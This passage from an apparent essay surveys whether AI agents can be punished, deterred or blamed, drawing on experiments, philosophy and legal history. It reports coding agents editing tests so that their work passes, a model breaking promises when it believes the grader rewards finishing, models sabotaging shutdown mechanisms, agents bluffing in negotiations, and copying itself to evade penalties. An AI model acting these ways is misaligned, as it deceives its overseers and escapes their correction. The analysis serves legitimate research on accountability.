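Some experiments aim the threat at the model's own score. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer exam questions or decline to. A correct answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer cost λ points, a number that the prompt stated. A model that is right with probability *q* should answer only if

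*q* − (1 − *q*)λ ≥ 0, which means *q* ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, a model should answer when it is at least 50% sure. At a penalty of 10 it should be at least 91% sure, and at 100, 99% sure. The models answered almost everything, whatever the penalty. GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of only 51% on one very hard exam, but still answered at penalties of 10 and above. Its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, was −0.69. If a separate program had applied this rule to the model's reported confidence, the score would have been almost exactly 0. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes the same failure in 11 frontier models with penalties from 1 to 100, and turns to using the penalties in training instead of just telling models about them.

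*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether small open language models would follow a scoring rule when they did not need to estimate their own accuracy. Each prompt showed a model its earlier answer, the probability that it was correct, and the scoring rule. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the stakes, the models averaged 0.037. The wording of the prompt mattered far more than the stakes. A line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. Raising the required confidence from 50% to 90%, which is like raising the penalty from 1 to 9, changed abstentions by less than one percentage point. Larger models may do somewhat better. Moon reports that four frontier models in earlier work abstained more as the stakes rose, though at the higher stakes they would still have scored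 better by never answering.

These results have two possible explanations. Losing points may not matter to a language model, just as losing money doesn't matter to a chess engine. Or the model may in some sense be trying to score well but fail to connect the penalty with its decision. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, but a threat fails to deter in either case.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested whether a threat of shutdown changes how often coding agents cheat. The agents received 20 small tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They were told to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that acceptance depended on passing every test. Two Claude models never cheated. Three other models cheated in 68% of episodes with no threat and in 67% under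 a threat of shutdown. The threat was a source of pressure rather than a penalty for cheating, and Ozer and Nti expected it to increase cheating, as repeated criticism for failure did, to 86%. Since the shutdown threat barely changed the rate, the result suggests that the prospect of shutdown had little influence on these models.

Some models cheated less when a note told them that a human auditor would review every file change, with no mention of a penalty. Cheating fell from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 57 of 60 episodes to 26 for Kimi K3. The note made no clear difference to DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3.7-Plus, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time. These comparisons between models are exploratory. In Ozer and Nti's preregistered analysis, the effects of pressure and of the auditor were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A plain instruction worked better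 than either. When the researchers added a sentence telling agents to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, and to report the conflict, no agent cheated in 280 episodes.

Models can also penalise each other. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) describes a game, run with open models, in which four players each received 20 points a round and chose how much to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot returned 0.4 points to each player, so a player gained 12 points by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. In one version, players could then spend 1 point to remove 3 from another player, so spending 4 points was enough to cancel that gain. The option to punish raises contributions among humans, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. The models that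 spent most on punishment tended to have the largest falls.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied a similar game with Qwen 2.5 models and offers a possible explanation. Human contributions usually decline over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. Teo concludes that these models choose a way of playing that suits the type of game and do not revise their beliefs about the other players during the game. If so, losing points in round three would have little effect on how they play round four.

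### Punishing a program or editing it

A simple learning program stores a value for each action, which is its estimate of the reward that the action brings. After acting, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward it received:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value).

Suppose it values an action at 1, receives a reward of −10 and has a learning rate of 0.1. The new value is

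1 + 0.1 × (−10 − 1) = 1 − 1.1 = −0.1.

If the program assigns the alternative a value of 0.5, it ranked the first action higher before the penalty and ranks the alternative higher now. This is punishment in the psychologist's sense, and it works even though the program did not know of a rule or expect the penalty.

The trainer could have put the program in exactly the same state without the −10 penalty, by opening its memory and replacing the 1 with −0.1. Nobody would call that edit a punishment. The process matters as well as the result. A prison sentence and a brain operation might leave a thief with the same aversion to stealing, but only the sentence would be a punishment. It is a punishment because prison is unwelcome to the thief, whatever it does to his later behaviour. Whether the −10 punishes the program therefore depends on whether anything about it is unwelcome to the program.

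The minus sign doesn't make a penalty unwelcome to the program. If we add 20 to every value and reward in the example, the old value is 21, the reward is 10 and the alternative is worth 20.5. The new value is 21 + 0.1 × (10 − 21) = 19.9, so the program still switches to the alternative, although it has never received a negative number. (Adding a constant can change behaviour in longer tasks, where the program affects how many rewards it collects.) For a program this simple, "editing" is a better description than "punishment". Its trainer probably sees it that way too, since trainers generally want a program to work and don't want to make it worse off.

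A neural chess engine learns from its losses only during training. In a released engine the learning rate is in effect 0, so the value in the example would stay at 1 however many penalties were applied. Its developers could train a new version on its lost games, but the copy on a user's laptop would play as before.

Different kinds of machines therefore need different penalties. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) considers programs that might collude, for example to keep prices high. For programs that learn from reward, it replaces fines with lower rewards. For agents built on language models, it suggests restrictions, such as rejecting their outputs, giving them fewer valuable transactions or excluding them from the network. Exclusion protects everyone else even if the agent learns nothing from it, so it works by incapacitation rather than deterrence.

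### When training makes reward a goal

If a system had come to pursue reward, a low reward would both change the system and work against one of its goals, as losing a queen works against a chess engine's goal of winning. This is hard to detect, because a model that pursues reward behaves the same as one that pursues what its developers intend whenever the intended behaviour earns high reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these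 preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to their supervisor.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, trained to cheat on tests was also much more sensitive to what the grader supposedly rewards than the ordinary version was.

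So training by reward can produce a model that acts on the prospect of reward, which means a penalty could work through deterrence as well as learning. How far these models seek reward varies with the task, whereas Sripada, in his argument about responsibility, treats the reward function as fixing what an agent seeks. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means, perhaps to avoid modification. A threat of low marks might influence either, but only while the model believes that a grader is present. Højmark and colleagues also warn that penalising bad behaviour may merely teach such a model where penalties apply, in which case it would be deterred but not reformed, in Benn's terms.

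### Where the penalty lands

In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The software that had been driving received nothing. Hu and Rong, in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, use the case to argue that identifying the system that caused a harm is not enough. A penalty also has to change whatever will produce the system's future behaviour. They call this corrective signal "pain", but it need not involve the suffering that Sparrow requires. They set four conditions and argue that current language-model agents meet none of them:

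- **Boundary.** There must be a bounded thing for the penalty to harm. An agent is a bundle of weights, prompts, tools, memory and passwords, and its owner can swap any of them.
- **Accumulation.** Penalties must add up in one continuing place. Owners can clear an agent's running text, move its memory to another agent and run many copies at once.
- **Consolidation.** A passing signal must become a lasting change. The weights of a released model stay fixed, and training it further can make it forget what it knew.
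- **Response.** The lasting change must affect what the system does next. Telling a model that it has been punished only adds words to its running text, and deleting the words removes the effect.

Hu and Rong think deterrence needs all four, which seems too strong. A notice on the wall can still deter a man who forgets everything overnight. Likewise, Gemini 3 Flash followed the purchasing rule more often when the fine was large, although it kept no memory from one trial to the next. A threat only has to be present when the agent chooses and involve something the agent tries to avoid.

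Learning does need something like these conditions, but whether an agent meets them depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is only the weights, Hu and Rong are right. If it also includes a file of notes that the software loads before every task, a note about a penalty can last for years and affect every later decision, much as a notebook can guide a person with amnesia. But the file is easier to lose than a memory, and it belongs to someone else.

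Having the information may also not be enough to change behavior. Hu and Rong describe patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe who could explain the risks in a gambling task but kept making harmful choices. GPT-5-nano looks rather similar, since it reported 51% confidence on average and answered anyway.

Resetting a system completely erases the effect of a penalty. If the owner of the simple learning program restores yesterday's backup, the value of −0.1 goes back to 1, and the program keeps nothing it learned from the penalty. Copying also limits a penalty, since a note in one agent's file does not reach the nineteen copies working alongside it.

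Copying also weakens the threat of shutdown. Suppose all twenty copies want only to raise money for the same project. One of them can bring in £300 by breaking a rule, with a 50% chance that a regulator will catch it and shut it down. If starting a replacement costs £5, the expected cost to the project is £2.50, far less than the £300 gain, so the threat fails. If the regulator instead takes £1,000 from the project's bank account, starting another copy does not recover the money. The expected cost is then £500, which is more than the gain, so the threat works.

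### Companies run by AI

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) bases a proposal for holding AI agents liable on roughly this idea. It first uses identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why penalties must follow goals. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, nothing that happens to Anna will deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and the law can deter them only by punishing both. The twenty copies are like the twins in the second case, so treating them as a single unit may be the only way to deter them.

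Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a new kind of company owned by humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, and it could act only by using a secure digital certificate. The AI at the top could give other AIs limited permission to use the certificate. Since almost any long-term goal requires money and computing power, the AIs in charge would have reason to guard the company's assets and to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Companies that shared control carelessly would tend to lose their assets and fail. Those that survived would each act more or less like a single agent and have assets that a court could take.

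For this to work, the AIs need only pursue goals, adapt to obstacles and find out about the penalty. They don't have to be conscious or to want anything in a deeper sense. Arbel and colleagues argue that if a fine sets back these AIs' goals, it will influence them even if they don't care about the law. The proposal wouldn't work on a chess engine. If a court put Stockfish in charge of a wealthy company and then fined the company into bankruptcy, the engine would still play the same moves.

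Hu and Rong object that a fine would reach the company and not the AIs inside it, whose weights would stay the same. They are right that the AIs wouldn't learn from the fine, just as bankruptcy removes a badly run company without teaching its AIs anything. But a fine can deter an AI without changing its weights. An AI manager that plans next month's work from the company's accounts can predict that a fine would leave it with less computing power, and can avoid the offence for that reason.

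Their other, more serious objection is that an AI might care about achieving its goal and not about the company, and might then copy itself elsewhere and leave the company to pay. They cite experiments in which several of thirteen frontier models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, one of them in up to 97% of trials. An agent like that responds to what would stop it, as Arbel and colleagues suppose, but it may do so by evading the penalty instead of obeying the rule.

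The purchasing experiment gives the proposal some support, because several models took a fine on their company into account. It also shows that a deadline can easily lead a model to disregard the fine. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task will ignore a fine that arrives afterward, even if it calculates perfectly.

The company's wealth also limits what a penalty can do. Suppose it has £10,000 and can gain £50,000 by fraud, with a 50% chance of getting caught. A court can take at most £60,000, so the expected penalty is £30,000 and the fraud still pays. To deter it, the law would have to make the company hold more money in reserve, or the company would have to be caught more often.

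## Whether a machine can deserve blame

A penalty can change behavior even when the person punished doesn't deserve it. If courts jailed the brothers of shoplifters, some shoplifters would probably stop stealing, but the brothers would have done nothing wrong. Similarly, a fine might make an AI agent obey a rule even if the agent could never deserve a fine. To be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of blame for an act. Philosophers disagree about what a system needs besides goals to be blameworthy, and about whether a blameworthy system would also deserve punishment.

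### Two taxi drivers

Altehenger and colleagues imagine a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules is usually profitable, but that breaking them can be quicker when nobody is watching. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around the man, and stopping or turning back would take time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody will find out, so he runs the man over.

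Tesber is a self-driving taxi with the same goal, and it has learned the same things about traffic rules. In the same lane, it detects the man, registers that nobody is watching, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to maximise profit, and does so. Most people would call Travis ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber is blameworthy in the same sense:

1. An agent is blameworthy for an act if a desire for something bad, or the lack of a desire for something good, explains the act. (Only desires for things for their own sake count.)
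2. Tesber can have desires, at least on most theories of what a desire is.
3. On the road it wants only profit, so it has no desire to avoid killing people.
4. If it had wanted strongly enough to avoid killing people, it would have stopped.
5. So its lack of concern explains the act, and it is blameworthy.

Step 5 needs more than step 4, because an absence explains something only if the missing thing could easily have been there. A lack of rain can explain a failed harvest because rain might easily have come. The crops would also have survived if aliens had given every creature on Earth eternal life, but nobody would explain the failure by saying that they didn't. Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber's lack of a desire not to kill meets this condition, because its designers could easily have given it that desire, or it could have learned it.

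This argument makes Tesber's blameworthiness depend partly on how easily an engineer could have changed Tesber. Suppose another taxi is so rigidly designed that giving it any new desire would take ten years. It runs the man over for the same reason and with the same indifference, but the argument no longer shows that it is blameworthy. Its rigid design does not seem to be a reason to blame it less.

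The argument does work well for mistakes. If Tesber's cameras had misidentified the man as a plastic bag, it would not have stopped even if it had a desire not to kill people, so a lack of concern would not explain his death.

The kind of blame involved here is fairly mild. Suppose one person steps on your foot because somebody pushed her, and another does it because she wants to hurt you. Your foot hurts equally either way, but only the second person has shown herself to be cruel. Blaming her, in this sense, means judging her to be cruel because of what she did and disapproving of it. It doesn't require anger or depend on where her cruelty came from. Travis would still be ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him so, although this might make it unfair to penalise him. The same reasoning applies to Tesber, whose designers made it what it is.

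Altehenger and colleagues say that this kind of blameworthiness does not justify punishment. People can think that someone is cruel and doubt that she deserves to suffer for it without contradicting themselves. So their argument supports calling Tesber ruthless, but a court would need a further argument to scrap it as punishment.

*The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) suggests that people may have good reason to blame an AI system even if it is not blameworthy. Blaming it can show a victim that others are on her side, and being blamed probably doesn't harm the system. This reasoning doesn't extend to punishment, because it relies on blame being harmless, whereas a penalty is meant to be unwelcome.

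### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

In 1981, newspapers reported that a malfunctioning robot arm at a Kawasaki factory in Japan had crushed a repairman to death against a machine. Dennett uses the case to ask what would make a killing by a robot a murder. Murder requires *mens rea*, or a guilty mind, such as a purpose or a belief that makes the act culpable. It doesn't require emotion, since the law does not excuse cold-blooded murderers for feeling nothing. Dennett thinks that Spock, the unemotional officer in *Star Trek*, could have a guilty mind.

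Deep Blue has purposes and beliefs, at least about chess, but Dennett thinks that moral responsibility also requires higher-order intentionality, his term for having beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. Deep Blue lacks this. It avoids searching the same branch twice only because its designers built that in as a fixed policy. Nothing in the story of Tesber suggests that it has higher-order intentionality either. It works out how to maximise profit and never considers whether it should want something else more than profit.

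HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, seems to meet the condition. It kills most of the crew after two astronauts plan to disconnect it. Earlier, it says it has never seen anything quite like a certain fault, so it not only reacts to the situation but notices that it is new. It also says it can't rid itself of a suspicion about the mission. Later it assures an astronaut of its enthusiasm, possibly to save itself. Dennett points out that HAL could say this insincerely only if it were also able to mean it.

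Remarks like these are weaker evidence when they come from an agent built on a language model, because the model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people describe their own doubts. The agent would provide better evidence by finding a flaw in how it chooses and correcting it in later tasks.

Even if HAL is responsible, it might have an excuse, and Dennett considers several. One is insanity. HAL may have states that, like emotions, shift its attention and change its priorities, and these could break down under stress as human emotions do. Another is brainwashing, since HAL's makers trained it for the mission. Dennett thinks training excuses an agent only if it leaves the agent unable to think for itself, so that it no longer responds to new evidence and good arguments.

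HAL could also plead duress, because it killed to avoid disconnection. Dennett replies that disconnecting HAL would be assault rather than murder, since removing its memory units without smashing them only puts it in a kind of coma. But HAL may not have known that the coma was reversible, in which case its trainers may be to blame for failing to tell it. HAL may also have believed that the mission would fail without it, and a human with that belief would face the same dilemma.

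Excuses don't apply to a calculator, because they are for agents that would otherwise be responsible. Duress also assumes that the agent responded rationally to a threat. For today's AI agents, the brainwashing excuse is probably the most relevant, because developers shape the agents' aims through training. A judge could test whether this excuse applies by giving the agent a good reason to abandon a harmful plan and seeing whether it does.

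### Whether moral understanding requires feeling

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a system that feels nothing can't be morally responsible. A moral zombie is an imaginary being that acts just like a moral agent but has no experiences, and she thinks algorithms are similar. She argues that responsibility requires understanding what it means to hurt someone, which requires having felt pain. She also argues that a system that feels nothing can't value anything. She says its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights, so it can't act for moral reasons.

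In *Moral Zombies*, a summary of her paper, Barrow (2022) describes a zombie that is pressing on someone's foot and stops when asked. A person would stop because it hurts the other person, but the zombie merely follows an instruction.

Part of this claim is testable. Suppose a hospital robot steps off a patient's foot when asked. Later, without being asked, it loosens a bandage that makes another patient wince and steers a trolley away from a sleeping patient's hand. The robot is treating other people's pain as a reason to act in new situations, which goes beyond following an instruction about feet. Véliz could reply that the robot has learned what to avoid without understanding why pain is bad.

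If a woman born without a sense of smell dumps rotten fish under her neighbours' window, knowing that it will disgust them, she is clearly to blame. Véliz can agree, because she thinks a basic acquaintance with pain is enough for people to extrapolate from, as those who have never given birth do when they sympathise with someone in labour. The woman knows unpleasantness from her other senses, so the example shows that people can be to blame without having had the particular feeling they cause, but not that they could be to blame if they had no feelings at all.

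Altehenger and colleagues reject Véliz's requirement, though they don't answer her in detail. The requirement would also be hard to apply, because nobody can directly observe whether a machine feels anything. Véliz says that nobody can prove that rocks don't feel anything either, so anyone who thinks algorithms do has to show it. Barrow objects that algorithms, unlike rocks, affect the world on their own, so a mistake about algorithms would matter more.

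### Understanding a reproach

Communicative theorists such as Duff think punishment is a reproach that should lead offenders to repent. On this view, offenders have to be able to understand the reproach, connect it with what they did and change their minds for the reason given. A calculator or a chess engine can't do any of this. An agent built on a language model can at least restate the rule, say why its act broke it and write an apology.

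Altehenger and Menges doubted in 2024 that language models could take part in a moral conversation, because the models couldn't explain or justify how they reached their decisions. Models do produce explanations, but it is hard to know whether these describe what led to the act. A judge can sometimes test an explanation. If a model's explanation for a lie is that it faced a deadline, she can remove the deadline and see whether the model still lies.

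Altehenger and Menges add that blame can start a valuable conversation even if its target can't take part. People still discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders and German Nazis who died long ago, and this helps the living understand their own moral reasons. The same could be true of condemning a machine. This fits theories on which punishment is a message to the community, but it doesn't fit Duff's, because a machine that can't follow the reproach can't repent, just as a dead slaveholder can't.

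Duff's reasons for adding hardship to reproach are weaker for machines. An agent doesn't need hardship to keep its attention on the offence if its software can load a note about it before every task. A machine could still apologise by accepting a burden, but only if it had something to lose.

### A psychopath and a young child

These views should also make sense of human cases. Suppose a psychopath robs and injures a stranger. He knows the law and knows he is hurting someone, but he feels no sympathy or remorse. Most people would blame him, but they would not think that a three-year-old who hits her brother with a toy truck deserves the kind of punishment a court imposes.

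| View | Psychopath | Three-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of concern (Altehenger and colleagues) | Blameworthy | Probably not blameworthy |
| Higher-order intentionality (Dennett) | Meets the condition | Barely meets it, if at all |
| Feeling (Véliz) | Has felt pain, but may lack the sentiments that morality needs | Has felt pain, but understands little about other people's |
| Communication (Duff) | Can follow a reproach, but it may not move him | Can follow a simple reproach, but not a criminal conviction |

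Altehenger and colleagues excuse young children because biology prevents them from having certain sophisticated desires, so they could not easily have had them. This seems doubtful for a three-year-old, since many children of that age already dislike hurting people. A second answer is more plausible, that it would not be so bad if children were blameworthy in the mild sense Altehenger and colleagues use. A parent can think that a child's blow was spiteful without thinking that the child deserves to suffer for it.

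If the child hides the truck before her mother comes in, she seems to have a belief about what her mother will believe. She may then be starting to meet Dennett's condition for responsibility, which is higher-order intentionality. But he says only that it is necessary, so a child can have some of it and still not be fully responsible.

The psychopath is a harder case for Véliz. Barrow says that Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that people need sentiments to motivate them morally. If those sentiments must include sympathy for others, the psychopath has the same excuse as an unfeeling machine. If his own experience of pain is enough, he can be responsible and the machine still can't. Communicative theorists must similarly choose whether offenders need only understand the reproach or must also be capable of caring about it.

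An AI agent built on a language model is more like the psychopath than the child. It knows far more law than a three-year-old, but it is unclear whether harm to other people matters to it in its own right. People who would excuse the psychopath because he can't care should probably excuse the agent too. Those who blame him because he knew what he was doing have less reason to excuse the agent, unless they think real knowledge of harm requires feeling.

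### Robots that respond to criticism

The philosopher Zac Cogley makes the case for punishing future military robots in the paper in The Gradient that introduced "machine guilt". He begins with what he calls the Design Argument:

1. To be useful in war, robots must deal with people, whose behaviour is too inventive for fixed rules. (Even self-service checkouts need a human to deal with unusual problems.)
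2. So the robots must learn from experience, including from their own mistakes.
3. People learn how to act in unfamiliar social situations partly from moral criticism and the threat of rejection.
4. So useful robots will also need to understand moral criticism and respond to it.

Cogley thinks engineers could eventually build such robots. He adapts a proposal for teaching self-driving cars how to behave in a crash. People would watch recordings and simulations of battles and score how right or wrong each possible action was, and a neural network would learn from the scores.

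He then argues that these robots would deserve blame for wrongs in their own field. To blame someone is to judge that they acted wrongly and to ask them to acknowledge it. A robot is a suitable target for both if it has done wrong, can register this, and can tell its critics that it is changing.

Cogley's reasons for punishing such robots are the good effects that people hope for when they punish each other. Punishment might teach the robot and deter others. It might also help restore trust, which matters because soldiers would work alongside these robots and treat them as ethical partners. If a robot had bombed soldiers who were surrendering, punishing it could show the enemy that their lives counted. Cogley adds the condition that punishing humans must really have these effects.

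However, the Design Argument shows only that useful robots must learn from criticism. A spam filter learns from complaints too, but nobody thinks it deserves blame for hiding an important email. Cogley's robots also represent acts as wrong and as more or less serious, but "wrong" might mean only "what the trainers scored low" to them.

An agent that can deserve blame should sometimes be able to recognise that it doesn't deserve the blame it gets. Suppose a robot accepts a group's surrender, and its commander rebukes it for wasting time. If the robot changes whenever someone in charge criticises it, it may bomb the next group instead. This requirement is close to Dennett's test for brainwashing, which is whether the agent can still think for itself.

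Sparrow, who first described the bombing, also argued that if robots could suffer enough to be punished, there would be less point in sending them to war instead of soldiers, because armies would still be risking beings whose suffering matters. Cogley replies that engineers can build robots that feel no pain and have few projects of their own. It is easier to justify sending such robots into battle, but harder to see how a penalty could be bad for them.

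It may also be a mistake to look for someone to blame. According to Cogley, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare military robots to bridges. If engineers properly design a bridge to survive the worst rain in 500 years, and it collapses in the worst rain in 1,000 years, nobody is to blame. Similarly, they think armies may use robots if the robots put civilians at less risk than human soldiers do and the risk is as low as technology allows. Cogley answers that better training might also make human soldiers safer for civilians, but a well-trained soldier who chose to commit a war crime would still be to blame. This reply works only if the robot makes choices as a soldier does. If it failed to see the white flags, the comparison with a bridge seems right.

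### The guilty mind in law

In 2019, Abbott and Sarch thought the law could answer the objection that AI cannot be culpable, for example by treating AI much as it treats companies, which also have no minds of their own. They still opposed punishing AI because it would be costly and require radical changes to the law. In 2026, Gervais and Nay argued in *The Phantom Agent* that the law uses intent mainly to decide who is responsible for what, not to describe someone's inner life. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, recognises four culpable states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Courts usually infer them from what people do. They also convict companies, by adding together what several employees knew or by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's.

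Gervais and Nay also tested whether AI agents behave in ways that courts would treat as signs of intent. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a server while the test environment kept producing faults, such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents bluffed about their budgets and costs although nobody had told them to.

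This is reasonable evidence that the agents acted with a purpose. But wanting to finish a server is not a guilty purpose, and a prosecutor would have to show that the agent intended or knew about some harm. The bluffing is closer to what criminal law covers, since fraud involves deceiving people for gain.

Gervais and Nay still reject criminal liability for AI. They say that punishment requires a target that people can blame and sanction in a morally meaningful way, and that an AI system cannot be punished, deterred or shamed. The claim about deterrence is too strong, because some of the purchasing bots in the previous section obeyed a regulation more often when the fine was larger, even though their company would have paid it. Their more convincing point is that an AI agent can escape the penalty by moving to another copy.

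They would rather ask whether the people who released the system were reckless, meaning that they consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose tests had shown Tesber's makers that it broke traffic rules whenever nobody was watching, and they put it on the road anyway. They could be guilty of recklessness even if none of them intended anyone's death. Refusing to run the tests might not protect them, because courts can treat people who deliberately avoid learning something as if they knew it. Legislatures could also make it a crime to release a dangerously uncontrolled system, even if it has not hurt anyone.

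Gervais and Nay think that civil liability and regulation will often be more suitable than criminal law. Suppose Tesber's makers had tested it thoroughly, found no sign of danger and had good reason to think it was safe. The company might still have to compensate the dead man's family, but nobody would be guilty of a crime, even if Tesber was as ruthless as Travis.

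## Why people punish machines anyway

The family of the man Tesber killed may want to see the taxi crushed as well as receive compensation, even if they think of it as only a car with a computer in it. Many people have similar wishes, and courts once acted on something like them. A judge who shares the family's wish should ask what it is evidence of.

### What people want done to machines

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 people in the United States about a harmful act in medicine or war. Each participant read about one offender, which was an AI program, a robot or a human. The offender acted either autonomously or under human supervision. Participants rated it on a scale from 0 to 3, with these average results:

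| | Machines | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Should be punished | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of what it was doing | 0.54 | 1.92 |

AI programs and robots scored almost the same. Participants thought machines were barely aware of their actions, but many still wanted to punish them.

Those who read about a machine had also rated whether punishing it would work, on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they doubted that punishment would achieve retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay a fine.

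Participants did think that machines could learn from their wrongdoing (0.55), and Lima and colleagues suggest that the wish to punish machines may be a wish to reform them. But their own data count against this, since participants who expected a machine to reform were no keener to punish it than the others were (the correlation was −0.02), while those who expected punishment to deter it were keener (0.34). A significant number of participants wanted no punishment for machines at all, which the averages don't show.

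Punishing a machine also seems to be less satisfying. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment*, Eng and Yam (2026) found that people judged machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it, but felt a weaker sense of justice afterwards than people who had punished humans. Their follow-up experiments replicated only some of these findings. Eng and Yam tested two possible explanations, one based on punishment as communication and the other on retribution. Either would make sense if people notice, after punishing a machine, that nobody received the message or suffered the penalty.

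People can blame a machine without believing that it has feelings. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, and 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one case. About two-thirds of participants gave the AI systems they use in daily life the lowest possible rating for both pain and pleasure. The amount of fault they assigned to the AI was at most weakly related to how much feeling or self-control they saw in such systems.

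So a judge's urge to punish a system is weak evidence that the system has goals, a stake or a guilty mind. The woman who smashed her calculator felt the same urge, and would have felt it just as strongly if she had mistyped the figure herself.

Researchers still know little about what would satisfy this urge. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, point out that nobody has established whether the public would regard deleting a program as punishment, or how the answer depends on the harm. It is also unclear what people would count as the accused when a system exists in many versions. People's impulses may also conflict with their considered views. In one experiment the paper describes, participants gave up some of their own money to leave a computer program that had cheated them with less, though they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

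### The statue that killed a man

In *Description of Greece*, the travel writer Pausanias tells of a bronze statue of Theagenes, a celebrated athlete from the island of Thasos. After Theagenes died, an enemy came every night and flogged the statue as if it were the man himself. One night it fell on him and killed him. His sons prosecuted the statue for murder, and the Thasians dropped it into the sea. They were following the Athenian lawgiver Draco, who had prescribed banishment even for lifeless things that fell on people and killed them.

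Later the crops failed, and the oracle at Delphi told the Thasians to take back their exiles. They did, but the famine continued, and the oracle told them that they had forgotten Theagenes. Some fishermen happened to catch the statue in their net. The Thasians put it back in its old place and sacrificed to it as to a god.

Pausanias wrote some six centuries after Theagenes lived, and much of his account may be legend. But according to *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England*, the Greeks did try unknown murderers, animals and inanimate things at the Prytaneum, a public building in Athens.

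The statue's case looks more like punishment than the calculator's does, because a rule covered lifeless things and a public authority enforced it. But lying at the bottom of the sea is no hardship for bronze. It could have been a hardship only for Theagenes, if the Thasians believed he was somehow present in the statue. The man who flogged it and the people who later sacrificed to it behaved as if he was. If the Thasians meant to make Theagenes suffer, they were at least trying to punish someone, though they were wrong to think he was in the statue.

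The sons received nothing, so the statue's sentence wasn't compensation. Cleansing best explains it, because a community can rid itself of a killer by expelling it, whether or not the killer minds. In the story, though, expelling the statue seems to have offended the gods instead of appeasing them.

### Forfeiting the thing that caused a death

English law had a related practice until 1846. After a fatal accident, the inquest jury could name the animal or object that had caused the death and put a value on it. The animal or object was called a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". The owner forfeited it, or its value, to the Crown or to a local lord or institution that held the Crown's right. The money was supposed to go to pious causes, to benefit the souls of the king, the dead person and all the king's subjects (Butler 2020, *Carts, Ships, and Trains*).

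That purpose is close to cleansing, but people used deodands for other ends. In about 1313, a merchant's servant drowned with £50 of his master's money sewn into his shirt. The Bishop of Ely had the right to collect deodands in the area, and his officials declared that the money had caused the death. Butler thinks the declaration was a pretext for taking the money, though one of her readers points out that £50 in silver coins weighed about 50 pounds, enough to drown a man.

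Juries could also be merciful. In 1386, a ten-year-old boy had a seizure on board a ship in port, fell onto some rocks and died. The jury could have declared the ship a deodand, but it blamed the rocks, which it valued at fourpence. The jurors were apparently more concerned with what the ship's owner would lose than with punishing whatever killed the boy.

Sometimes juries wanted the owner to pay. Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes a railway crash at Sonning on Christmas Eve 1841 that killed nine people. The company had put the third-class coaches close to the engine, and when the train hit a landslide, the heavy goods wagons crushed them. The jury attached "great blame" to the company and imposed a deodand of £1,000, which came close to punishing the company rather than the train.

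Deodands occasionally compensated victims' families too. When a stuntman died in 1837 because his parachute failed to open, the Treasury gave the parachute to a fund for his widow. In 1833, a jury apparently got a shipowner to support another widow by threatening him with a deodand. But families had no right to the money, and judges often struck down large deodands on technical grounds.

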